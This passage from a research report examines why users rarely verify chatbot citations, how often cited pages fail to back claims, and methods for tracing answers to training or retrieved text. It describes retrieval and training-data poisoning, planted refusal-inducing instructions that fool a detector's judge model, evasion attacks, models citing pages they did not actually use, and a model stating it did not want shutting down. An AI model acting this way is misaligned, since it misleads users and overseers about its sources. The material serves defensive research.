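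Warren and colleagues found small effects as well. They showed each of 5,151 people a single screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about gardening, physics or blood-pressure medicine. Some versions displayed source icons, and others displayed a confidence label or percentage. People trusted answers with source icons slightly more than answers with percentages (a difference of 0.16 standard deviations), but many versions produced no more trust than a plain answer. The effects disappeared once participants learned whether the answer was right. The screenshots had no working links, so the experiment measured first impressions and can't show whether the icons would have led anyone to check the sources.

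The wrong answers in that experiment contained large errors, such as advice to water a snake plant every day and a drug dose five times the usual starting dose. Participants still rated the wrong answers 3.63 out of 5 for accuracy on average, compared with 3.78 for the right ones. Readers without specialist knowledge can't be expected to recognise a planted falsehood from the answer alone.

None of these experiments showed participants a deliberately corrupted source. The closest substitutes were broken, irrelevant or random links, which should be easier to catch than a planted page because a planted page does support the answer. The evidence that people miss bad references therefore suggests they would miss poisoned ones too, but none of the experiments measured how often.

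### Why people accept an answer without checking

In Kim and colleagues' experiment, people who clicked on a source spent 2.1 minutes on the question, compared with 1.1 minutes for people who had sources but ignored them. When the chatbot was wrong, those who clicked found the right answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who didn't. If the extra minute caused this improvement and a chatbot is wrong once in 20 answers, checking every answer would take about 20 extra minutes per wrong answer and prevent a mistake in about one in eight of those cases. That is more than two and a half hours of checking per mistake avoided, so skipping the check is sensible when the question is trivial.

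However, people don't describe effort as the main obstacle. Respondents to Warren and colleagues' survey were almost neutral on the statement that fact-checking takes too much time, averaging 2.92 out of 5. One interviewee, though, said she would probably not check if she was in a rush.

A fluent explanation also makes a wrong answer more convincing. Kim and colleagues added explanations written by ChatGPT to some of the chatbot's answers, chosen at random. The explanations helped when the chatbot was right, but when it was wrong and gave no sources, they reduced participants' accuracy from 21.8% to 17.2% and raised their confidence from 4.9 to 5.5 out of 7. The share who wanted to ask a follow-up question fell from 65% to 28%. Explanations may also have slightly reduced clicking on sources, but that drop was small enough to be due to chance.

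Half of Yazan and colleagues' participants used a friendlier chatbot, which opened with "Amazing question!" and added emojis. They agreed with its wrong answers more often than people who used the neutral version, but the friendlier tone had no clear effect on whether they checked. Fluency and warmth thus seem to affect mostly what people believe, with little or no effect on whether they look further.

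Many readers take the citation itself as a sign of quality. Participants told Kim and colleagues that sources made an answer more credible, and one called missing links "a red flag". One of Warren and colleagues' interviewees thought a link made it seem as if the chatbot had actually done research. This fits Ding and colleagues' finding that one citation was as persuasive as five. There is weaker evidence that this trust stops people from checking the sources. In Li and Aral's experiment, people spent about six seconds longer on answers with references, so the links attracted at least some attention.

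Interfaces can make sources easy to overlook. Chapekis and colleagues note that a phone may hide all the sources for an AI Overview until the user taps a button. Ouyang and Narechania found that the nine chatbots all put references in the text but differed in whether they also listed them at the side, above or below. Participants consistently hovered more than they clicked, which suggests that people will glance at a source when it takes almost no effort. The comparison can't show which layout works best, because the chatbots also differed in the number and quality of their references.

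The last explanation is that little seems to be at stake. In Warren and colleagues' survey, 39% of people said that an important or high-stakes subject prompted them to double-check. More people thought it important to know when a chatbot was unsure about health (79%) than about everyday matters such as recipes (59%). In their experiment, people also trusted the medical answers slightly less. These results are self-reported, though, and people may behave differently. Yazan and colleagues cite an earlier experiment with medical questions, also led by Kim, in which people with access to an AI checked other sources less and answered fewer questions correctly than people without it.

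Most of the laboratory questions were trivia, such as the water content of skin, where a wrong answer harms nobody. People may well check sources more often when they are about to take a drug or ring their bank, but the victims of fake support numbers show that they don't always.

### Whether checking leads to better answers

In Kim and colleagues' experiment, people who clicked on sources did better, especially when the chatbot was wrong.

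| | Participants' accuracy when the chatbot was wrong | When the chatbot was right |
|---|---|---|
| Sources shown and clicked | 37.0% | 81.7% |
| Sources shown but not clicked | 24.2% | 74.8% |
| No sources shown | 19.5% | 72.7% |

Participants chose whether to click, so the first two rows may partly compare careful people with careless ones. However, the researchers randomized whether sources were shown. When the chatbot gave a wrong answer without an explanation, showing sources raised participants' accuracy from 21.8% to 31.8%, which is good evidence that access to sources helps. Still, nearly two-thirds of the people who clicked got the question wrong.

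These results also depend on the sources being good. Kim and colleagues checked the sources in their study and found them real, relevant and mostly accurate, so a link beneath a wrong answer usually led to a page that contradicted it. If the source were poisoned, reading it would probably make the reader more confident in the falsehood.

Checking worked less well in Yazan and colleagues' study, which used questions that websites answer differently. One question was which South American country has the most plant species after Brazil. The correct answer was Colombia, but the chatbot sometimes answered Venezuela, which also appeared as the answer in a Wikipedia list. Participants who visited more websites were no more accurate. A reader who checks a well-planted falsehood could face the same difficulty, because the falsehood will also appear in the search results.

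Yazan and colleagues suggest consulting other AI tools as a strategy, and people who tended to do this were more accurate overall. But they did no better on the questions where they consulted other tools more than usual, which suggests that the habit is more common among people who are good at such tasks. The link with accuracy was also clear only when the first chatbot had been right. The strategy could fail against a poisoned web page, since a second assistant may retrieve the same page.

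Yazan and colleagues cite five experiments by Aslett and colleagues (2024) in which searching online to check whether news articles were true made people 18–22% more likely to believe false or misleading ones. On a subject with a data void, checking a claim this way may therefore leave a reader more misled than not checking it.

### Designs that encourage checking

A few design changes have increased checking, at least by weak measures. Participants in Ding and colleagues' experiment were more likely to inspect citations when there were five than when there was one, though it is also easier to move a mouse over one of five citation numbers by accident. Warren and colleagues cite earlier work in which people engaged more with evidence that opened in a dropdown beside the answer than with links to other sites. Their own interviewees preferred dropdowns to pop-ups and wanted to see the exact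 passage a claim came from.

Encouraging people to ask for sources can also lead them to get more sources, but it may not improve their answers. In a preliminary study with 16 people, Kim and colleagues first let participants use ChatGPT as they liked, then showed them examples of useful follow-up requests. ChatGPT supplied sources in 17 of 48 tasks before the examples and in 30 of 47 afterwards. Participants kept the same answer in 44 of the 47 tasks and changed a wrong answer to a right one in the other three.

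Warnings about uncertainty reduced trust by more than references had raised it. When Li and Aral highlighted statements for which Google had found conflicting evidence or none, trust fell by 0.157 points and people spent five seconds less on each answer. This suggests that people respond to warnings by discounting an answer and moving on. It doesn't show that warnings discourage people from checking sources, because the highlighted versions had no links to open. Discounting the answer would still protect someone if the warning marked the poisoned statement, but a system that counts agreeing pages might not mark it.

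Confidence labels carry a similar risk. Warren and colleagues' interviewees disagreed about what "85% confident" meant, and some changed their interpretation during the conversation. One took high confidence to mean that the chatbot had already verified the answer, so she didn't need to check it herself. If a chatbot relied on a poisoned page and displayed high confidence, a user who read the label this way could skip a check that might have revealed the problem.

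Quoting the relevant passage beside each claim makes checking quicker and should reveal when a chatbot has misread a genuine page. But it could backfire if the page was planted. A walker who saw "the water is safe to drink" quoted from a laboratory report might feel no need to check further. The walker needs information from outside the page, such as who runs the laboratory or whether any other source disagrees.

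Kim and colleagues' results suggest that readers can use visible disagreement to spot errors. Some of their chatbot's wrong explanations happened to contradict themselves. In one, the chatbot claimed that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave population figures that put the share at about half. Participants answered correctly 30.3% of the time when a wrong explanation contradicted itself and 16.7% of the time when it didn't. The contradictions occurred in only three of the 12 questions, so differences between the questions may account for part of the gap. If an assistant's search found the council's warning, displaying it next to the bottling firm's report would give the walker a similar clue.

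## Whether citations show what an answer rests on

A reader who opens the links under an AI answer can check whether each page exists and supports the sentence that cites it, but can't tell from the links whether the system used the page when writing that sentence.

Wallat and colleagues illustrate the difference with a question about the capital of Germany. Suppose a chatbot retrieves one page that gives the capital as Berlin and another about Berlin's nightlife. It answers "Berlin" and cites both pages, along with a web address it made up. The made-up address leads to an error message, and the nightlife page exists but doesn't identify the capital. The first page passes both of the tests a reader can run, because it exists and supports the answer. But any large model learns the capital of Germany in training, so this one may have written "Berlin" from memory and cited the page because it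 agreed. The reader would see the same answer and links either way.

### Missing pages and faulty references

Commercial chatbots and research agents made up 3–13% of the web addresses they cited, according to *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026). Most tests of citation support assume that the cited page will load, so they overstate how reliable citations are. If 10% of links are invented and 90% of the real pages support the sentences that cite them, only 81% of all links lead to a supporting page.

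*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, describes AI assistants citing invented web addresses on broadcasters' own sites. The Norwegian broadcaster NRK worried that readers who followed these links would think it had removed stories on divisive subjects without explanation.

References to medical papers can go wrong in more ways than a link can. *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5* compared the model's references on orthopaedic treatment with the records in PubMed, a database of medical papers, and found that 49.34% were correct in every detail. Reliability could be lower than this, because a flawless reference can still lead to a study that doesn't support the claim. It could also be higher, because a typing error counted as a failure even though a reader could often still find the right paper, so the figure is not strictly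 the upper bound the paper calls it. Each answer had only one grader, a medical student.

### Pages that don't back the sentence

In early 2023, Liu, Zhang and Liang put 1,450 queries to each of four AI search engines and had people read the cited pages (*Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, 2023). The pages fully backed 51.5% of the sentences in the answers, and 74.5% of the citations supported the sentence they accompanied. The rate for sentences is lower partly because a sentence with no citation counts as unsupported. The 34 annotators had to pass a qualifying test, and on the 250 answers that three of them judged, any two agreed more than 82% of the time. That agreement is high enough to trust large differences between engines, such as the one between Perplexity, where the cited pages fully backed 68.7% of sentences, and YouChat, where they fully backed 11.1%.

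The engines with the most accurate citations got the lowest ratings for helpfulness. The correlation was −0.96, although it comes from just four averages, one per engine. Liu and colleagues suspect this happens because engines copy text from the pages they find. For example, when asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, Bing Chat copied sentences about biological evolution, so its citations were accurate but its answer didn't address the question.

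The EBU study covered fewer answers but used far more judges. In May and June 2025, 22 public broadcasters asked the free versions of four assistants the same 30 news questions, and 271 journalists rated the 2,709 answers without knowing which assistant had written them. They found significant sourcing problems in 72% of Gemini's answers, 24% of ChatGPT's, and 15% each of Copilot's and Perplexity's.

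These rates aren't comparable with the 2023 ones, because "sourcing" covered missing links and unsuitable sources as well as unsupported claims. Gemini gave no direct link in 42% of its answers. In 54% it used phrases such as "according to RTVE", Spain's broadcaster, without a link that would let readers check. The broadcasters had begun each question with a request to use their material where possible, and the EBU and BBC suggest that Gemini may have complied only in its wording. People who ask questions without such a request might see fewer of these unlinked attributions.

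Other failures are harder to blame on the wording. In late May 2025, five weeks after Pope Francis died, ChatGPT told the Finnish broadcaster Yle that he was the current pope. It cited the Wikipedia article about Yle as a source for his biography. Yle's journalists called such references "ceremonial citations" because they give an impression of research without supporting the claims.

The journalists were well qualified to judge, but they had to decide for themselves when a problem was "significant". They also reported that a single answer could take several hours to check. The broadcasters have a stake in the result, and one of them, CBC/Radio-Canada, is suing OpenAI. Still, the BBC's comparison with its own earlier test doesn't seem slanted against the AI assistants. It shows Copilot's rate of significant sourcing problems falling from 27% to 10% in six months, while Gemini's stayed at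 about 47%.

Checking at that pace is too slow to keep up with new models, so Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) used a language model as the judge in *Cited but Not Verified*. They had 14 models search the web and write research reports, then tested every citation. The table shows some of the results.

| Model | Link works | Page is on the right topic | Page backs the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
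| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

Newer models have since replaced most of these, and even within the table a newer model wasn't always better. The pattern across the columns matters more than the ranking. Someone who opens a link and skims the page will nearly always find a working page on the right subject, and may stop there. They would have to read carefully to notice that the page lacks the particular number or date.

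The last column may be too harsh. When a citation came at the end of a passage, the software applied it to every earlier sentence that had no citation, including some the model may not have meant it to cover. The judge also counted a claim as unsupported when it was unsure. Onweller and colleagues calibrated the judge by reviewing 50 to 100 of its decisions by hand, which is a small sample for such a demanding task. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* cites another benchmark in which 78% of citations from OpenAI's research agent and 94% of those from Claude with search supported their claims. The models and questions also differed, so it is unclear how much of the gap comes from the judging.

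Citations supported a smaller share of claims when models were allowed to search more. When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on GPT-5.4's tool calls, which include its searches, from two to 150, the share of claims backed by the cited page fell from 79% to 17%. For Claude Opus 4.6, it fell from 80% to 58%. The links still worked and the pages were still on topic. The researchers think the models mix up which fact came from which page. Longer reports might also have more sentences sharing a citation, which would lower the score under the counting rule.

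Even a source that fully supports an answer may not be enough. *When fluency outpaces provenance*, a paper on health misinformation, adds the question of whether the source is adequate for what the reader intends to do, which depends on things like its date and the people it studied. In the EBU study, Copilot told a BBC journalist that a bird flu vaccine trial "is underway in Oxford", but its source was a BBC article from 2006.

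### Answers from memory with a page attached

Wallat and colleagues tested for post-rationalisation, in which a model answers from memory and then finds a page to cite. They used Command R+, which Cohere had trained to give cited answers. After the model answered a question, they took a short phrase for which it had cited a source, such as "Emperor penguin", added it to the end of a document the model had not cited for that phrase, and asked again. The phrase alone does not support any claim, so a model that cites the altered document is probably matching words.

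Command R+ cited the altered document 12% of the time when the document was random, 57% when it was relevant but previously uncited, and 55% when the model had already cited it for something else. The 57% is the share of altered documents that were cited in the condition with the highest rate, though people sometimes repeat it as the share of citations that are unfaithful. The relevant documents may also have contained some real support. The test shows that a few words in a document could lead Command R+ to cite it, but it does not measure how often unfaithful citations occur in everyday use.

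van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked inside a smaller model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. They ran each question twice, once with a helpful document and once with an irrelevant one, and copied pieces of the model's internal activity from one run into the other. If a copied piece made the model more or less likely to begin a citation, it played a part in the decision.

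The decision to cite depended heavily on whether a name in the question, such as Uganda, also appeared in the document. The model's internal representation of the answer was not among the strongest influences. When the parts involved in citing were amplified by 20%, the model supplied more than 90% of the citations it had been leaving out, and its answers hardly changed. So citing and answering are at least partly separate in this model. The experiments that located these parts used one-sentence documents and simple facts, and a larger model reading real web pages may work differently.

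*Cited but Unused* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) gives the best estimate of how often models answer from memory, using a four-step method.

1. Find a number, usually a year, that appears in both the answer and the retrieved passages.
2. Replace it with a false one everywhere in the passages, including the titles.
3. Ask the question again.
4. If the model gives the false number, it used the passages. If it repeats the original, it answered from memory.

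For example, the team changed the founding date of the Seljuk Empire to 1866 in every passage. The model still answered 1037 and cited two passages that now contradicted that answer.

Across six open models, 1.2% to 15.7% of the claims came from the model's memory rather than the page. Within one model family, the rate rose from 1.2% for the smallest model to 13.3% for the largest (14 billion parameters). Four of the six models cited reliably. They attached citations to 89–100% of their claims from memory, about as often as to claims from the page, so readers could not use the presence of a citation to tell where a claim came from.

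The rates depend on how far off the false date is. For the 14-billion-parameter model, the rate was 8.5% when the date was two to five years off and 17.6% when it was more than a century off. Rejecting an absurd date is reasonable, so the lower figure is probably fairer. An early version of the method left the titles unchanged, so models could read the true date there, which roughly doubled the apparent rate. Three people judged 120 cases without seeing the automatic labels, and their majority vote matched the labels 82.8% of the time.

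Abbas and colleagues also tested software that checks whether a passage supports a claim, and it identified claims the model made from memory no better than chance. They argue that such checks can't work because the model chooses a page that agrees with what it has written. That is true of ordinary pages, but the passages in this experiment no longer contained the remembered date, so a reliable checker should have caught every case. The result is better evidence that the checkers miss wrong dates, which is a problem because researchers commonly use them to grade citations.

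The claims that did not come from memory are more alarming for someone worried about poisoning. One 7-billion-parameter model could give the original number for 220 of the claims without any passages, yet it still followed the altered passages for 191 of them. The 14-billion-parameter model did a little better, because in about a quarter of all cases it repeated the false number but added that the source looked wrong, as when it reported that the last season of *Jersey Shore* had aired in 2029. It flagged the source in about 8% of cases when the false date was only a few years off. The smaller models almost never flagged the source.

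### Pages that were read but not cited

Assistants also read pages they don't cite. In *The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results*, Strauss, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared the search logs with the visible citations for 13,929 answers given in spring 2025 by models with web search switched on.

| | GPT-4o | Gemini | Perplexity's Sonar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pages in the search log (median) | 2 | 4 | 10 |
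| Pages cited (median) | 2 | 0 | 5 |
| Answers with no page in the log | 24% | 34% | 2% |
| Answers with no citation | 25% | 92% | 11% |

Strauss and colleagues doubt that GPT-4o cites everything it reads, though it appears to. About 7% of its citations led to pages missing from its log, and the researchers suspect that OpenAI trims the log to little more than the pages the model cites. An empty log may therefore mean either that the model answered from memory or that OpenAI left out the pages it visited. The Global Disinformation Index ran into the same problem when Claude searched without producing citations.

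A page in the log may not have influenced the answer, and the study didn't test whether the citations were accurate. The data also came through the interface for software developers. In the EBU study, where journalists used the consumer version of Gemini, 42% of answers had no direct link, less than half the share in the developer data.

A cited page may contribute very little to an answer. When a Belgian broadcaster asked Perplexity about the renaming of the Gulf of Mexico, the assistant listed nine of the broadcaster's pages but referred to only three. The other six included a 2012 report on a mumps outbreak.

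Huang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) measured this more systematically in *Answer Bubbles*. They split AI summaries into single factual statements and used software to estimate how likely each cited page was to support each statement. For Google's AI Overviews, pages from Reddit and other social sites scored 22 percentage points below the average for the pages cited with them, while Wikipedia pages scored five points above it. Google's summaries thus link to forum discussions that support relatively little of what the summaries say.

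The method may explain some of this. Huang and colleagues took each page's best-matching passage, which favours long pages because they have more passages. Short pages appeared to be badly neglected, but nearly all of that effect disappeared when the team averaged over passages instead. Wikipedia articles tend to be long, so their advantage may shrink too. Nobody checked the software's judgements by hand for this study.

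Forums can also do harm despite a low average. The Cornell Tech experiments showed that a few planted sentences in a long Reddit thread can get an invented business into a report. If a summary took one sentence from a thread and ignored the rest, the thread would score poorly on this measure even if the user acted on that sentence.

Huang and colleagues also found that GPT-4o-mini used 40% fewer tentative words, such as "perhaps", when it searched than when it answered from memory. They did not compare the answers with the cited pages, so it is unclear whether the summaries dropped doubts that the pages expressed. Either way, a reader gets fewer hints that the evidence is weak.

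### Why a poisoned page can pass

If the chatbot told the walker that Aldermoor's water is safe and cited the bottling firm's fake laboratory report, the source of the claim, its answer would pass every test of citation support described here. An assistant that improved its citation scores by keeping closer to its sources, as Bing Chat did in 2023, would repeat the report more exactly.

The links are even less help if the false claim came from a source the answer doesn't cite. The model may have learned the claim from text planted in its training data, then cited a genuine walking guide that happens to make the same claim. A walker who checks the guide finds a respectable page, and a developer who removes it from the index leaves the cause in place. Or the chatbot may have based its answer on the fake report but cited only the council's page on how to find the spring. A careful reader might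 notice that the council's page doesn't mention safety, but nothing in the answer would lead anyone to the report.

Opening links is therefore a good way to catch an assistant misreading or inventing a source, but a poor way to detect deliberate falsehoods in the source itself. Finding a page that the assistant retrieved but didn't cite requires the search log, which the company holds. Strauss and colleagues want providers to record every page a system retrieves and every page it cites in a standard format that outsiders can inspect. An investigator could tell from such a log that the chatbot had fetched the fake report, but not whether the report had changed the answer.

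## Tracing an answer back to the text that caused it

The direct way to find out whether a retrieved page changed an answer is to ask the question again without that page, which takes seconds. Doing the same for a training document means training a second model without it, and testing every document would mean repeating this billions of times. Researchers therefore estimate what retraining would show, or settle for finding training text that matches the answer.

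### Estimating the influence of a training document

Influence functions came from statistics in the 1970s, and Koh and Liang adapted them to neural networks in 2017. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, write the score of a training example z for an answer z′ as

I(z, z′) = ∇L(θ*, z′)ᵀ × H⁻¹ × ∇L(θ*, z)

θ* is the trained model's weights, and L is the loss, which is high when the model gives a text low probability. The three parts are easiest to follow from right to left.

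- **The training gradient**, ∇L(θ*, z), gives the direction in which the training example pushes the weights, and how hard.
- **The inverse Hessian**, H⁻¹, converts that push into a movement. The Hessian H is the curvature of the average training loss, which also determines how far poison shifts a model's weights. One example barely moves the weights where the loss curves steeply, and moves them much further where it is nearly flat.
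- **The test gradient**, ∇L(θ*, z′), translates the movement into a change in the probability of the answer.

A positive score means that the answer would become less likely if the developer had left the example out.

Suppose a model has two weights, with a curvature of 4 for the first and 0.5 for the second, so the inverse Hessian multiplies the first component of a gradient by 0.25 and the second by 2. The answer "the water is safe" has the gradient (1, 1). A travel blog in the training data has the gradient (2, 0), and a forum post has (0, 2). Taking the dot product of the answer's gradient with each document's gradient gives both documents a score of 2. With the inverse Hessian, the blog scores 0.5 and the forum post scores 4, because the post affects a weight that the rest of the training data constrains only weakly.

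This calculation is impossible to do exactly for real models. The Hessian has an entry for every pair of weights, which for a model with 7 billion weights is about 49 billion billion numbers. The calculation also requires a gradient for every training document. Shortcuts differ mainly in how they treat the curvature. GradSim ignores it and compares compressed gradients directly. TrackStar estimates it from the gradients of the training examples and the questions. K-FAC, in theory the most faithful of the three, approximates each layer's curvature as a product of much smaller matrices.

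Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), a team led from Anthropic and the University of Toronto, used a refined version of K-FAC to apply influence functions to models with up to 52 billion parameters. The largest model studied this way before had about 300 million. Their paper, *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, tried to explain several answers, including an assistant's statement that it didn't want to be shut down. In a model with 810 million parameters, the most influential passages merely shared words with the answer, such as "continue" and "existing". One was about Anglican bishops in colonial America. In the 52-billion-parameter model, the top passages shared few words with the answer but had a similar theme. The most influential was a science-fiction scene in which a spaceship's computer pleads with its crew to stay.

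The study also found that influence was spread over many passages, so an ordinary answer may not trace back to any single one. A planted claim about an obscure spring might be an exception, but Grosse and colleagues were studying how models generalise, not looking for poisoned text. Influence also fell almost to zero when a passage stated the key phrases in the opposite order, which may reflect how models learn rather than a fault in the method.

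The team could search only a fraction of the training text. They also analysed pretrained models rather than the finished assistants that people talk to.

### Whether the scores find the right documents

An influence score is hard to check because nobody knows which documents a large model learned a fact from. Sindlinger and colleagues avoided this problem by training small models themselves. They trained one model on data that included a set of sentences expressing a particular fact or grammatical pattern, and another without those sentences. If only the first model learned the fact, it must have learned it from those sentences, and a good method should rank them highly.

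They trained GPT-2-type models on between 68 million and 5.6 billion tokens and scored samples of about five million sentences. On average, the top-ranked sentences were relevant to the answer, but they didn't always contain the fact or pattern itself. How often they did depended on the subject, the size of the model and the approximation. Someone investigating the claim about Aldermoor might therefore find a page about the village's footpaths at the top of the ranking instead of the fake laboratory report.

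Sindlinger and colleagues also scored each training sentence on a correct statement and on a wrong version of it, then subtracted one score from the other. This should cancel out the scores of sentences that only share the statement's topic or style. Comparing "the water is safe" with "the water is unsafe" in the same way might help an investigator.

Results for larger models are not encouraging. Sindlinger and colleagues cite a 2025 study of models with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters, in which documents supporting a fact appeared among the 500 most influential in only 30–55% of cases. They also cite work in which BM25, a keyword search method, found documents stating a fact better than the gradient method TrackStar did. However, *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) mentions other benchmarks on which gradient methods beat keyword search. The same paper finds that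 attribution gets worse when the training text contains redundant documents. This would make poisoned text harder to trace, because attackers usually plant more than one copy.

The formula is unreliable partly because it assumes that training ended at the lowest point of the loss, and developers rarely train for that long. It also predicts the effect of removing only one document at a time. If 250 documents taught a model to respond to a trigger, the model would probably still respond after one was removed. Even real retraining gives a noisy answer, since two training runs on the same data differ by chance. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several recent studies in which influence estimates only weakly matched what happened when researchers changed the data.

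Attackers can use these scores too. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* describes Infusion, an attack that uses influence functions to choose which existing training examples to alter. So far it has worked reliably only on image models, and its effects on language models fade with longer training.

Software libraries such as *dattri-LLM* (2026) are meant to make attribution practical for large models. The computation required still limits how much text the methods can cover, so Sindlinger and colleagues scored only a sample of sentences, even for their small models.

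### Searching the training data for the same words

Finding identical text takes much less computation than estimating influence. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that searches all of the OLMo models' training data, about 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens, in an average of 4.5 seconds per answer.

OLMoTrace is fast because its index sorts every position in the training text by the words that follow it, much as a dictionary sorts its entries, so the software can find any phrase in a few steps without reading the whole collection. For each answer, it finds the longest stretches that appear word for word in the training data and keeps those made of the rarest words, about 23 for an answer of typical length. It then retrieves up to ten documents for each stretch and ranks the documents by relevance using BM25. When OLMo wrote that the Space Needle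 "was built for the 1962 World Fair", a user could see the documents containing those words and often the address of the original web page.

Such a match shows that the words were in the training data, but not that they produced the answer. Liu and colleagues warn users not to treat the documents as causes of the answer or as evidence for it. The phrase "is safe to drink from" may appear on a thousand pages about various springs, most of which will have had nothing to do with the model's answer about Aldermoor. If a phrase appears in more than ten documents, the system picks ten at random, so it could easily leave out a planted page.

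The reverse error, missing the text that did cause an answer, is more serious. Suppose the bottling firm's pages said that walkers could safely fill their flasks at Aldermoor. A model could learn from them that the water is safe and say so in different words, leaving nothing to match. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports this problem in computer code. Renaming a program's variables broke long matches into short fragments that many files shared, and OLMoTrace no longer ranked the true source first. An attacker who published many paraphrases would unintentionally make tracing harder in a similar way.

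OLMoTrace also needs the complete training data, which is public for OLMo. OpenAI or Google could index the training data of their own models, but outsiders couldn't.

### Removing passages from the model's input

Retrieved passages are easier to investigate because the investigator doesn't have to train a model. In a leave-one-out test, the investigator deletes one passage and measures how much less likely the original answer becomes. This takes one extra run of the model per passage, or per sentence for finer detail. *AttriBoT* (2024) reduces the computation with shortcuts such as first using a smaller model to discard passages that probably had little effect on the answer.

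*ContextCite* deletes many sources at once, in random combinations. Its sources are usually single sentences, but the method works for whole passages too.

1. Make a number of versions of the input, each with a random half or so of the sources deleted.
2. For each version, calculate the probability p that the model would write the original answer.
3. Fit a simple formula to the results: log(p / (1 − p)) ≈ b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_d v_d, where each v is 1 if the version contains that source and 0 if it doesn't.
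4. Use each source's weight w as its score.

The left-hand side is the log-odds of the answer, which suits a formula of this kind because it can take any value, unlike a probability. The fitting procedure also sets small weights to zero. This works because an answer usually depends on only a few sources, and it keeps the number of runs low. In one example, 32 versions were enough for an input of 98 sentences.

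The ContextCite paper tests the method on two small models, which answered questions about Wikipedia articles and summarized news stories. Even with 32 versions, ContextCite did at least as well as leave-one-out and several other methods at finding the sentences whose removal made the answer less likely. In tests with an instruction hidden in the input, it ranked that instruction as the most influential source more than 95% of the time. However, a single hidden instruction is fairly easy to find because nothing else in the input has the same effect.

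### Two copies of the same falsehood

Suppose the assistant has retrieved five passages about the Aldermoor spring. Two are fake laboratory reports from the bottling firm that call the water safe. The others are a council notice with no test results, a hotel review and a page of directions. The model answers "safe" with 90% probability if it is given at least one of the fake reports, and 10% if it is given neither.

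Deleting either report leaves the probability at 90%, so leave-one-out gives each of them a score of zero, the same as the hotel review.

Five passages can be kept or deleted in 32 combinations, which divide as follows.

| Fake reports kept | Combinations | Probability of "safe" |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 8 | 90% |
| Only the first | 8 | 90% |
| Only the second | 8 | 90% |
| Neither | 8 | 10% |

The probability is always 90% when the first report is present. When it is absent, the probability is 90% in half the combinations and 10% in the other half, an average of 50%. The first report therefore raises the average probability by 40 percentage points, and so does the second. Fitting ContextCite's formula to all 32 combinations, before any shrinking of small weights, gives each fake report a weight of about 2.2 and each of the other three passages a weight of zero.

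The formula correctly identifies the two reports that caused the answer, even though it describes the model badly. It predicts that deleting one report would lower the probability of "safe" from 96% to 75%, when the probability would not change. The investigator should use the weights to list reports that may have caused the answer, then delete both reports together and ask the question again.

Each additional copy halves the weight each one gets, because a copy makes a difference only when all the others happen to be missing. With three fake reports, each would get a weight of about 1.1. With five, each would get less than 0.3, which the fitting procedure might round down to zero. Deleting more passages at a time would help. If each version omitted about 80% of the passages instead of half, the other four copies would all be missing 41% of the time instead of 6%.

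This may be one reason ContextCite did poorly in *Who Taught the Lie?* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025), where the attackers planted five texts per question. It missed 24–36% of the planted texts, depending on the attack, and wrongly flagged a similar share of the clean ones. AttriBoT did worse. The researchers' own explanation is that both methods rely on a single measure of what each text contributes.

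### Tools that start from a wrong answer

An operator who knows that an answer is wrong can look only for the passages that support it, instead of scoring everything. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) present a system for this, RAGForensics, in *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. A user reports the question and the wrong answer. The system retrieves the top passages for that question and has a language model judge whether each one is designed to produce the reported answer. It removes the passages the model flags, retrieves replacements and repeats the check until it has a full set with none flagged.

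The judging model is instructed to ignore whether the passage is true, because its own knowledge or its training to avoid harmful material could otherwise interfere with the judgement.

In its developers' tests, which covered three attacks and three datasets, RAGForensics missed at most 3.2% of the planted texts and wrongly flagged at most 2.7% of the legitimate ones. The developers then designed two attacks to evade it. One added a sentence claiming that the text supported the correct answer, and the other inserted the correct answer itself. These attacks raised the highest miss rate to only 4.7% and the highest false-positive rate to only 4.3%.

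A few months later, *Who Taught the Lie?*, by much the same team, introduced a successor called RAGOrigin and reported a more serious weakness in RAGForensics. Some attacks try to make a system refuse to answer instead of giving a false answer. The instructions in their planted texts also misled the model that RAGForensics uses as a judge. The table gives the ranges for Natural Questions and HotpotQA.

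| Aim of the attack | Planted texts missed by RAGForensics | Planted texts missed by RAGOrigin | Honest texts accused by RAGForensics | Honest texts accused by RAGOrigin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A chosen false answer (five attacks) | 0–1% | 0% | 2–6% | 0–3% |
| A refusal (four attacks) | 54–87% | 0% | 0–4% | 0–3% |

Across five datasets, the refusal attacks still succeeded 55–97% of the time after RAGForensics removed everything it flagged. After RAGOrigin's removals, no attack in the main tests succeeded more than about 1% of the time.

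RAGOrigin doesn't ask a model for a verdict on each text. It takes the knowledge base in batches, starting with the texts that best match the question, and has the model answer from each batch alone. It stops once half the batches no longer produce the wrong answer. This also catches planted texts that ranked just too low to affect the first answer but would move up after a clean-up. Each text in those batches then gets a score:

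responsibility = (similarity to the question + relevance to the question + support for the wrong answer) / 3

Similarity comes from the retriever's embeddings. For the other two parts, a small language model calculates how probable the text makes the question, and then how probable it makes the wrong answer. The system puts all three on a common scale and averages them. It then sorts the scores into two groups and labels the texts in the higher group as poisoned, so nobody has to choose a cut-off.

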